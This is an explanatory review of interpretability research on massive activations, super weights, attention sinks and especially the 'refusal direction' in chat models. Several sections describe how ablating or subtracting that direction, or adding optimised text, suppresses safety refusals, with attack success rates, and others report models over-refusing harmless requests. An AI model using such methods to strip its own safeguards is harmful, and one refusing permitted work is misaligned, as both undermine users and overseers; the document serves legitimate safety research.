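*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) approximated each layer by a matrix. The direction that the matrix stretches most predicted the sudden growth in token norms, which fits the account of a shared direction.

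The first token differs from the others because it can attend only to itself. Every later token receives a mixture of value vectors, and mixing averages out their differences. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to anything earlier. It immediately became an attention sink, as the first token normally is. Amplifying the difference between its attention output and the average had the same effect, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not.

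Almost any token will spike if it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary first, and over 98% of them spiked in each of the seven models they tried. Full stops and line breaks can also spike later in a text, because they attend strongly to themselves in the early layers and so partly escape the averaging.

### From a huge number to a constant vector

Normalisation, which rescales each token's stream before every block, makes the massive activation useful to later layers. Leaving out a set of learned scaling factors, the rule is

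normalised h = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the width of the stream and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. Suppose a token has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. Its length is about 1,002. After normalisation, the large entry is 63.9 and the others are only 0.06 in size.

The resulting vector is nearly the same for every spiking token, because the spike is much larger than the entries that distinguish one token from another. Sun and colleagues found that different spiking tokens pointed in almost exactly the same direction after the amplifying layer. Li and colleagues found that the first token's largest normalised entry in Llama-2-7B was 263 times the average.

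A constant input for the first token gives it a constant key vector in each attention head. In some heads, the queries of most other tokens match this key well, so the first token attracts attention regardless of the text. This is useful when no other token is relevant to a head, because the head's attention proportions must still add up to one.

If a massive activation works as a constant, replacing it with its average should be harmless, while zeroing it should hurt performance. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that the 2024 paper on massive activations found this pattern. When they tested a small GPT model themselves, zeroing the four largest activations cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones made no real difference. They attribute part of the effect to the way massive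 activations push a token's representation away from the points where neurons switch on or off, which makes the model more stable when the input is slightly disturbed.

Sun and colleagues found that one or a few late blocks cancel the spike before the model predicts the next token, by adding an equally large value of the opposite sign to the same entries.

### Growth during training

The position of a massive activation seems to depend on the random seed used in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m, an open research model, trained with different seeds. The three largest entries in the first version were all in different positions from those in the second and third. The paper also followed one version through training. Its eventual top three entries were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000,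 and their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits how large they get. In small models trained by McClendon and colleagues, the peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay rate, so quadrupling the rate roughly halved the peak. Sun and colleagues saw the same tendency in a much larger model, with seven billion parameters, where the largest activation reached 3,818 with ordinary weight decay and 12,275 without it.

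The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, has the opposite effect. AdamW, the standard optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's past size, which boosts small but steady gradients. In Pythia, the raw gradients supporting the large entries were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, but they were strong enough after AdamW's division.

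### Optimizer or architecture

McClendon and colleagues take this as support for the argument by Elhage and colleagues (2023) that Adam, AdamW's predecessor, causes outliers to fall on single entries of the stream. The stream has no natural axes, so a large vector could just as well be spread over thousands of entries. But Adam rescales each weight separately, so it treats some directions differently from others.

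Sun and colleagues have stronger evidence that architecture determines whether the outliers become massive. They trained Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time.

| Design | Perplexity | Attention-sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
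| Normalisation replaced by a curve applied to each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention heads of width 8 in place of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads. Changing the normalisation shrank the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41 without making the model worse. Replacing the gated MLP block with an older design had little effect, as the spike still reached 3,369. Changing AdamW's settings altered the size of the spikes but left them above 1,400.

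Both the architecture and the optimizer seem to contribute. Normalisation makes one enormous value useful to the model, and the optimizer helps concentrate that value in a single entry of the hidden state. A super weight probably needs both, because one weight in a down-projection can write to only one entry.

The pattern may extend beyond transformers, though the evidence conflicts. Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations in image classifiers, including ResNet-18, which has no attention. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found early spikes in the language models GPT-2 and BERT but none in four vision models, one of them also a ResNet-18. It measured the inputs to down-projections, or their counterparts, while Fahradyan and colleagues looked at the running representation, where ResNet-18's large values build up gradually. A network can therefore have massive activations without the neuron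 spikes that point to a super weight.

### Do super weights cause attention sinks?

Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks survived the removal of a super weight, which suggests that the sinks do not depend on it. However, Su and colleagues found that removing the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by roughly 90% or more across the layers. Wesel found a weaker effect in the same family of models, but removed single weights rather than whole experts.

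The results may differ because the experiments left different amounts of the massive activation in place. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the activation by 75%. In the example above, a cut of that size, from 1,000 to 250, lowers the entry's normalised value only from 63.9 to 62.0, so the key vector would barely change and the sink should survive. This would also fit Yu and colleagues' finding that restoring the activation repaired little of the damage to perplexity, since most of the damage must then have had another cause. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

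Ablating a single entry can also miss a causal link if other entries have the same effect. When McClendon and colleagues ablated each of the three leading entries separately in a partly trained Pythia-410m, the share of attention on the sink fell by at most 0.015. Ablating all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

In a trained model of the usual design, the super weight probably helps to create the sinks through the massive activation. But sinks don't necessarily need super weights. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model without standard normalisation had the highest sink ratio in the table and almost no spike, so it had learned to mark the first token in some other way.

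During training, attention sinks may even lead to massive activations, rather than the other way round. Chen and colleagues (2026), whose theory McClendon and colleagues build on, argue that a token attracting much attention also collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it. Normalisation divides those gradients by the overall size of the token's activations, so a massive activation limits them. When Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients by other means, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

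Li and colleagues removed the first token's initial advantage instead, by normalising the output of each attention head. In models with 152 million parameters, this suppressed the sinks, more than halved the dominance of the largest entry and lowered the average prediction error slightly, from 2.78 to 2.74. A model trained with a super weight needs it to work properly, but at least at this small scale, a model trained to have less extreme activations predicts text just as well.

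## The refusal direction

Zeroing a super weight destroys a language model's ability to write fluent, useful text, but researchers can suppress refusal without destroying that ability. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Newer models have replaced all 13, but most later work on refusal inside language models starts from this result.

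### The difference between two averages

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model and recorded the residual stream h after the end of each request. They then subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average h on harmful prompts) − (average h on harmless prompts)

r = d / ‖d‖

Researchers call this method difference-in-means. The refusal direction r is a vector of length one. Each layer and token position gives a slightly different candidate for r, so the team compared them on separate prompts. They kept the candidate whose removal suppressed refusal best, provided that removing it hardly changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

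They removed the direction by ablation:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

In a stream with only two dimensions, for example, two harmful prompts might give the vectors (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5). Two harmless prompts might give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The difference d is then (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

| Prompt | h | Projection r·h | After removing r | After adding d |
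|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (4, 6) | 7.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | |
| Harmful 2 | (6, 4) | 6.8 | (1.92, −1.44) | |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | (4, 6) |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | (1.92, −1.44) | (6, 4) |

For the first harmful prompt, the projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and subtracting 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The first harmless prompt ends up at the same point, so later layers receive the same input for both. Adding d to the harmless prompt instead moves it to exactly where the harmful one was. In a real model the match is never this close, because the stream has thousands of dimensions and the prompts also differ along many other directions.

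Removing the direction also overshoots, because it sets the projection to zero, while harmless prompts in this example average 2.0. Mueller's warning against treating zero as a neutral value therefore applies to directions too.

### Removing it and adding it

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an earlier post by the same team, sets out the hypothesis behind the two interventions, which is that many different harmful requests lead to one intermediate feature, and the model refuses once that feature is in the stream. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, which tests whether the direction is necessary. Injecting it should cause refusal, which tests whether the direction is sufficient in the looser sense.

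Both effects also appear in newer models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Subtracting a difference-in-means vector got past refusal on 80 to 85% of the harmful prompts. With the vector added, the models answered at most 3% of the harmless ones. (They subtracted a fixed amount of the vector, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed whatever amount was present.)

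*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions increased refusals strongly in a Llama model, moderately in a Qwen model and less in a Gemma model. A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

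Steering works less well on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that changing the residual stream had less effect when the existing chain of thought was kept than when the model could rewrite it under the same steering. A compliant chain of thought also influenced the answer after the steering stopped. Refusal in these models seems to depend on the text they have already written as well as on the direction.

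Arditi and colleagues reported that removing the refusal direction reduced general ability only slightly. In Llama-3-70B, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in every model, including by 2.3 points in Llama-3-70B. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

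The refusal direction is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues caution that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger. They also found that it already distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in base models, which seldom refuse. Safety training therefore probably works at least partly by linking refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

### What writes the direction

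The residual stream is a sum, so the direction must come from the outputs of particular blocks. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for those blocks in four open models. In each model they chose the layer where removing the direction worked best, then considered the 27 to 39 components upstream of it (the token's starting vector and all the earlier attention and MLP blocks).

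They removed the direction from the outputs of individual blocks before these outputs reached the stream. Testing every combination of blocks would have taken too long, so they started with all the blocks and then left one more unchanged at each step, always the one that seemed to matter least. At first they judged this by how much of the direction remained in the stream, and later by how many harmful prompts the model answered. They stopped when leaving another block unchanged would have noticeably weakened the effect.

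| Model | Blocks kept | Share of upstream components | Effect retained | Attack success using only the other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 attention, 8 MLP | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 2 attention, 9 MLP | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 attention, 8 MLP | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 attention, 7 MLP | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

"Effect retained" compares the result with that of removing the direction from the stream itself at one layer. Siu and colleagues call each set of blocks sufficient, meaning that it is enough to intervene on those blocks. For refusal itself, however, the intervention tests whether the blocks are necessary, because it takes something away and refusals stop. The last column shows a clear division between these blocks and the rest in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-Mini. The division is less clear in Qwen3-4B, where the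 remaining blocks also carry a useful part of the signal.

The sets are not unique. At the start of the second stage, leaving any single block out of the intervention made almost no difference, so many of the choices were close to ties. When Siu and colleagues broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 blocks appeared in every run for a given model and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some runs, but the models' success rates hardly changed.

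Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the direction. Some of them wrote along it mainly when the prompt was harmful, whereas the MLP blocks tended to write along it for any prompt. Attention therefore seems to supply much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Together, the selected blocks accounted for only 50 to 63% of the direction, and many small contributions from other blocks made up the rest.

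Two other experiments point to attention. Arditi and colleagues found that a text suffix that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing weakened the output of the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) estimated a refusal direction from the attention output in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and could use it to defend the models against attacks. A direction estimated from the accumulated stream degenerated. It hardly mattered where the direction was added, so the advantage came from estimating it from the attention output.

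Cheng and colleagues traced how adding the refusal direction affects the model. They treated the model as a network of connections, each running from one component's output to a later component's input, and found that 8 to 11% of the connections reproduced 85% of the steering effect. The direction mostly changes what attention heads pass on, rather than which tokens they attend to. Freezing the attention proportions reduced the steering effect by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%.

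The choice of blocks can also affect how much general ability a model loses. In Phi-4-Mini, removing the direction from every upstream block lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 points on GSM8K. Siu and colleagues cut these losses to 2.0 and 1.4 points by intervening only on the selected blocks, and on about half the dimensions of their outputs. The other three models lost less than two points on either test even with the full intervention, consistent with the small losses that Arditi and colleagues reported.

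### How many dimensions matter

Siu and colleagues also claim that the direction itself is sparse, meaning that it lies mostly in a limited number of the stream's dimensions. The largest entries of r, covering 51 to 54% of the dimensions, made up 95% of its squared length. Intervening on the selected blocks with only these entries retained 86 to 99% of the effect of the full intervention.

But almost any direction would pass this test. If a vector's entries are random draws from a normal distribution, the largest 55% in absolute value also account for 95% of its squared length. In Siu and colleagues' plots, the entries of the refusal directions roughly follow a normal distribution, apart from one to eight outliers per model.

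Their two control experiments don't settle the question. In one, they steered with only the smallest entries and found little effect, but those entries made up only 5 to 10% of the direction's squared length. In the other, they randomly rotated the direction but not the model's activations, and the effect almost disappeared. The rotation appears to replace the refusal direction with an unrelated one, which should fail however many dimensions it uses.

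Cheng and colleagues have better evidence that a small share of the dimensions can be enough for steering. They chose which entries of the vector to keep by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by size. They could set about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B and keep most of the steering effect. In the Llama model, a vector with only 9 nonzero entries out of 3,072 worked almost as well as the full one on one set of harmful prompts.

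The other entries may still carry signal. Cheng and colleagues also dropped a random 40% of the entries with little loss, which suggests that the signal is redundant. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found a similarly spread-out vector in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the ten largest entries held only 1.9% of the total magnitude. A few dimensions can be enough to control refusal even though the direction extends across most of them.

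### One direction, many weights

The claim that safety lies in one direction is about a model's activations. It means that refusal depends on the residual stream's projection onto a single direction, whichever parts of the model produced it. This doesn't imply that the model stores the behaviour in a few weights, and a model could store it in a few weights without refusal depending on a single direction.

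Suppose a neuron in the two-dimensional example has outgoing weights (2, 1). Their projection onto r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) stops the neuron from writing along r and leaves the weights (0.8, −0.6). Both weights change and neither becomes zero. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a direction from the stream everywhere is equivalent to making this kind of change in every matrix that writes to the stream. The change to each matrix has rank one, which means that two vectors describe it completely, but it alters practically every entry.

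The number of weights involved even depends on the choice of axes. The stream has no natural axes, so in Llama-3.1-8B one could rotate it, and the matrices with it, until the refusal direction lay exactly along one axis. Removing the direction would then mean zeroing one row in each matrix that writes to the stream, along with one entry in each token's starting vector:

32 × (14,336 + 4,096) + 128,256 = 718,080 weights

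That is less than 0.01% of the model, compared with up to 2.9 billion weights on its actual axes. The direction and its effect on refusal are the same in both cases, but a developer who wants to freeze or retrain particular weights has to work with the matrices as they are.

Even a small set of blocks contains far more than a few weights. The set for Mistral-Small-3.2 contains eight MLP blocks and two attention blocks. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the matrices that write to the residual stream from such a set would hold about 500 million weights. Restricting the change to 54% of the dimensions would still mean changing about 270 million of them.

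A super weight is a single weight that dominates what the model writes along one axis of the residual stream. Many blocks contribute to the refusal direction, and the experiments on it give no evidence that a single weight dominates in the same way.

### Strengthening refusal on images and video

The same direction can make a model safer. Many multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text, consist of a language model with a vision component attached. Developers have much less harmful image data than harmful text to train these models on. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini therefore tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone also works on images (*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, 2026).

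It did, but it also made the models refuse safe images. At one layer of Gemma 3, strengthening the direction made the model refuse 96.4% of them. This happened because both safe and unsafe images projected strongly onto the text-derived direction, so it partly measured whether an image was present.

To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues took the model's average activation on randomly coloured images, m, and subtracted it before measuring the projection. They then steered only if the result was positive:

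s = max(0, r·(h − m)) r

If s is zero, the method, called MARS, treats the input as safe and lets the model continue as usual. Otherwise, it moves the stream along r by the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for text prompts that the model accepts and one for those it refuses. This keeps the stream from moving far beyond its normal range. MARS picks the layer using text prompts and the coloured images, and needs no harmful images or further training.

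D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption pairs of safe and unsafe images. They measured the models' general ability with MMMU, a test made up of questions about images.

| Model | Refusals, unsafe images | Refusals, safe images | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
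| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images, slightly more than the 97.1% of unsafe ones. The text-derived direction also raised the refusal rate for harmful videos paired with harmless-looking questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5.

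These rates come from matching refusal phrases, so they show that the models declined more often but don't measure how harmful the remaining answers were. Qwen3.5 also lost more ability than the paper's description of "modest over-refusal" suggests. Its MMMU accuracy fell by a quarter, and its score on a harder version of the test fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. Yet it refused almost none of the safe images, so a low refusal rate on harmless captioning doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities after steering.

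## Whether refusal has one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from a chat model's residual stream stops most of its refusals. But other directions might work just as well, and researchers have proposed two alternatives to a single direction. One is that refusal occupies a cone, a continuous range of directions that all have the same effect. The other is that different directions control different parts of refusal, such as recognising harm, declining to answer and giving a reason.

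The single-direction finding has held up in replications. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model refused no harmless requests before or after. The rival accounts are meant to explain the refusals that remain and why models refuse in such different ways.

### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it stop refusals of harmful prompts without changing the answers to harmless ones.

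Removing an optimised refusal direction harmed truthfulness less than removing the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. Some of the harm to truthfulness in earlier experiments therefore came from how researchers estimated the direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

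Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N whose mixtures all have the same two properties:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

These mixtures form a concept cone. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three, it is an eighth of three-dimensional space. The formula excludes negative values of λ because they would work against refusal.

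The team tested 256 random directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Cones with more dimensions contained more directions that had little effect, especially in small models. Larger Qwen models had working cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest).

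Different directions in a cone also seem to affect different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues tried a few directions on each prompt and kept the most effective. This stopped more refusals than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction. The advantage disappeared when they allowed many attempts.

### Why perpendicular directions can depend on each other

Perpendicular directions may seem to be separate mechanisms, but the geometry guarantees this only at the point of ablation. If r·v = 0, removing v leaves the projection onto r unchanged:

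r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h

Later layers then read the altered stream, and they may write less along r than they would have done.

Two perpendicular directions can both be necessary for refusal and still belong to a single mechanism. For example, a model's residual stream could have two entries, x and y. One layer sets x to 1 if the prompt is harmful, the next layer copies x into y, and the model refuses if y ends up above 0.5. Removing either axis stops the refusals, because the two ablations break the same chain at different points.

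Something similar happens in Gemma 2 2B. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either of them weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(h, λ) = cos(h after ablating μ, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The entries x and y fail this test, because removing x also removes y.

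The researchers added this condition to their search and still found several refusal directions, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of the others. Each one stopped more refusals than a random direction did, though the later ones worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect of ablating them together grew with each direction added, and ablating four or more had a greater effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

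An optimiser might find directions that the model never uses. To check this, the team searched for text that would weaken one of the independent directions, and found some. The text bypassed refusal on 36% of prompts, about as often as ablating the direction did, so text input alone can affect this direction.

This is good evidence against a strict single-direction account, but it doesn't show that a model has several complete refusal mechanisms. Suppose that separate layers set two entries in the stream, x and y, to 1 on harmful prompts, and that the model refuses when x + y exceeds 1.5. Removing x stops the refusal but leaves y unchanged. If the stream has thousands of other entries of similar size, removing x also hardly changes its length, so the two directions are very nearly representationally independent even though they are inputs to the same decision. If each direction could cause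 refusal alone, the model would still refuse after one was removed. The independent directions are therefore more likely to be partial inputs to a shared decision, although some may matter only for certain prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, so the search may have missed more distinct mechanisms.

### Recognising harm and refusing

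Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguish a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and read the two at different tokens. A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the user's text. The whole request is in context at both the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, so either could carry information about it.

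To find out what information each position contains, Zhao and colleagues compared prompts the model handled correctly with harmful prompts it accepted and harmless prompts it refused.

| Prompt | Resembles, at the end of the instruction | Resembles, at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful prompts | Accepted harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

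At the end of the instruction, the model's activations group by whether the instruction is harmful, but by the end of the chat template that follows, they group by whether the model will refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the first position, and the refusal direction is the same difference at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

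Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no.

| Request | Usual answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No | No |

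(They added the harmfulness direction for harmless requests and subtracted it for harmful ones.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction makes the model refuse without changing its judgement of harm. The first row is weak evidence for this, because the direction might only push the model towards the word "No", and the second row suggests that it does. A reader of the team's post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* made a related objection, that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the direction's name describes its function, and that it may elicit words of refusal more than a considered decision to decline. Still, adding the harmfulness direction pushes the answer the opposite way from adding the refusal direction, which would not happen if they were two versions of the same signal.

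Other results also separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. The ability to write a harmful answer also seems to depend on partly different weights from refusal. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 as a detector, which was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to tie the two directions together, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

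The activation at the last token of an instruction depends partly on which token that is, which can distort a measure of harmfulness taken there. If most of the harmful prompts end in a full stop and most of the harmless ones in a question mark, the difference in means will partly measure punctuation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the final token explained the harm direction's values in 71 of 75 training runs. After a correction for the final token, the values still agreed between identically trained models about as well as the refusal direction's values did, so some signal remained. Punctuation can't easily explain why adding the harm direction turns "No" into "Certainly", so the steering experiment is stronger evidence than the grouping of activations.

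### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, for example when they lack the ability to fulfil a request or the information to understand it. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for eleven categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that are unsupported, incomplete, impossible to settle, or addressed to the model as if it were a person. Joad and colleagues call the eleventh "over-refusal", but they computed its direction by comparing unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, so it is closer to another safety category.

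Directions from different samples of the same category were nearly parallel, with average cosines above 0.95. Between categories in Gemma, cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Two random directions in a stream of this width would have a cosine of about 0.02. The categories' directions are therefore far more similar than chance would produce, but they differ by much more than sampling error would explain.

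Some of the difference comes from the choice of dataset. The four non-safety categories all come from one benchmark, CoCoNot. A safety direction from another benchmark, WildGuardMix, had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 with the directions for those categories, while a safety direction from CoCoNot had similarities of 0.55 to 0.72.

Joad and colleagues argue that, despite these angles, all the directions act as one control for refusal. With strong steering, each direction made Gemma refuse nearly everything, but differences between directions can't be seen once a model refuses everything. At a moderate strength, all eleven made it refuse 91 to 99% of the harmful prompts, but refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%. The directions for unsupported and incomplete requests were among the most selective, and the one for professional advice was the least selective.

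Ablation separates the categories more clearly. After the researchers removed a safety-derived direction from Gemma, it refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety category, but still refused 34 to 45% in the four non-safety categories. After the equivalent ablation, Llama refused 11 to 49% of the prompts in the non-safety categories, and Qwen refused 15 to 47%. The test prompts were ones that Gemma had refused before ablation, so only Gemma's figures measure a change from 100%.

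The paper also reports that a direction from a mixture of all eleven categories suppresses refusal broadly, by 70 to 87% depending on the model. In the appendix, these figures match the results for the best of several ways of building the direction, and the figure for Qwen matches the result for a direction that uses only one safety dataset. Mixtures with equal numbers of prompts from every category did much worse on average.

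| Model | Refusals stopped by single-category directions | By equal mixtures, average | By the published direction, safety | By the published direction, non-safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 46% | 97% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–40% | 38% | 79% | 52% |
| Qwen-7B | 1–92% | 35% | 92% | 76% |

(The Llama test included prompts that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama might have answered some of them anyway.)

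One direction can therefore suppress many kinds of refusal, which suggests that they share a component. Yet even the most successful direction left more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals in place. The angles between directions don't fully predict how well they suppress refusal. Random samples from WildGuardMix usually give nearly parallel directions, but in Gemma one direction from that dataset stopped 2% of refusals and another stopped 76%.

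Mistaken refusals complicate the account further. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The difference was almost perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.10, though one comparison with a separate dataset gave 0.39. Similarly, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that the representations of mistakenly refused prompts lay among those of accepted prompts for the same task. These findings are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' result that, at the end of the template, refused harmless prompts resemble refused harmful ones, although the studies used different models and prompts. If refused and answered harmless prompts barely differ along the usual direction, that direction probably still represents harm to some extent, even at the later token position.

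### Reasons and wording

Differences between datasets matter less in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, which uses 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has a question the model can't answer, a question it shouldn't answer, and an acceptable version of each, all on the same topic and in a similar form. The first question might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and the second for a real person's private number.

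In six models, the directions for the two types of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. In Gemma-2-9B the similarity was 0.71, much higher than most of the values Joad and colleagues found between safety and non-safety categories. Careful matching and the choice of the best layer probably explain some of the difference.

The researchers then split each direction into a common part, halfway between the two, and a specific part. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 1 for the whole direction. This isn't additional evidence of sharing, because the length follows from the cosine c:

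common part = √((1 + c)/2)

If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.75, each has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the direction halfway between them. A test with classifiers is more informative than these similarities: classifiers trained to detect safety refusals were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. A safety direction therefore seems to capture more of what the two types share than a knowledge direction does.

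The common direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy", and it became prominent only in the last layers. The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. This order fits the wording, but the model must already have detected the reason in some form before it could decide to refuse. The classifiers also performed unequally from the early layers onward, so the late layers probably turn an existing distinction into words.

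In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested wording more directly in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector into a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the features for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused all questions about itself. Removing the features for questions about itself cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, and left harmful-request refusals at 95%. But the model didn't reveal much more about itself, because evasive answers replaced most of the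 lost formal refusals.

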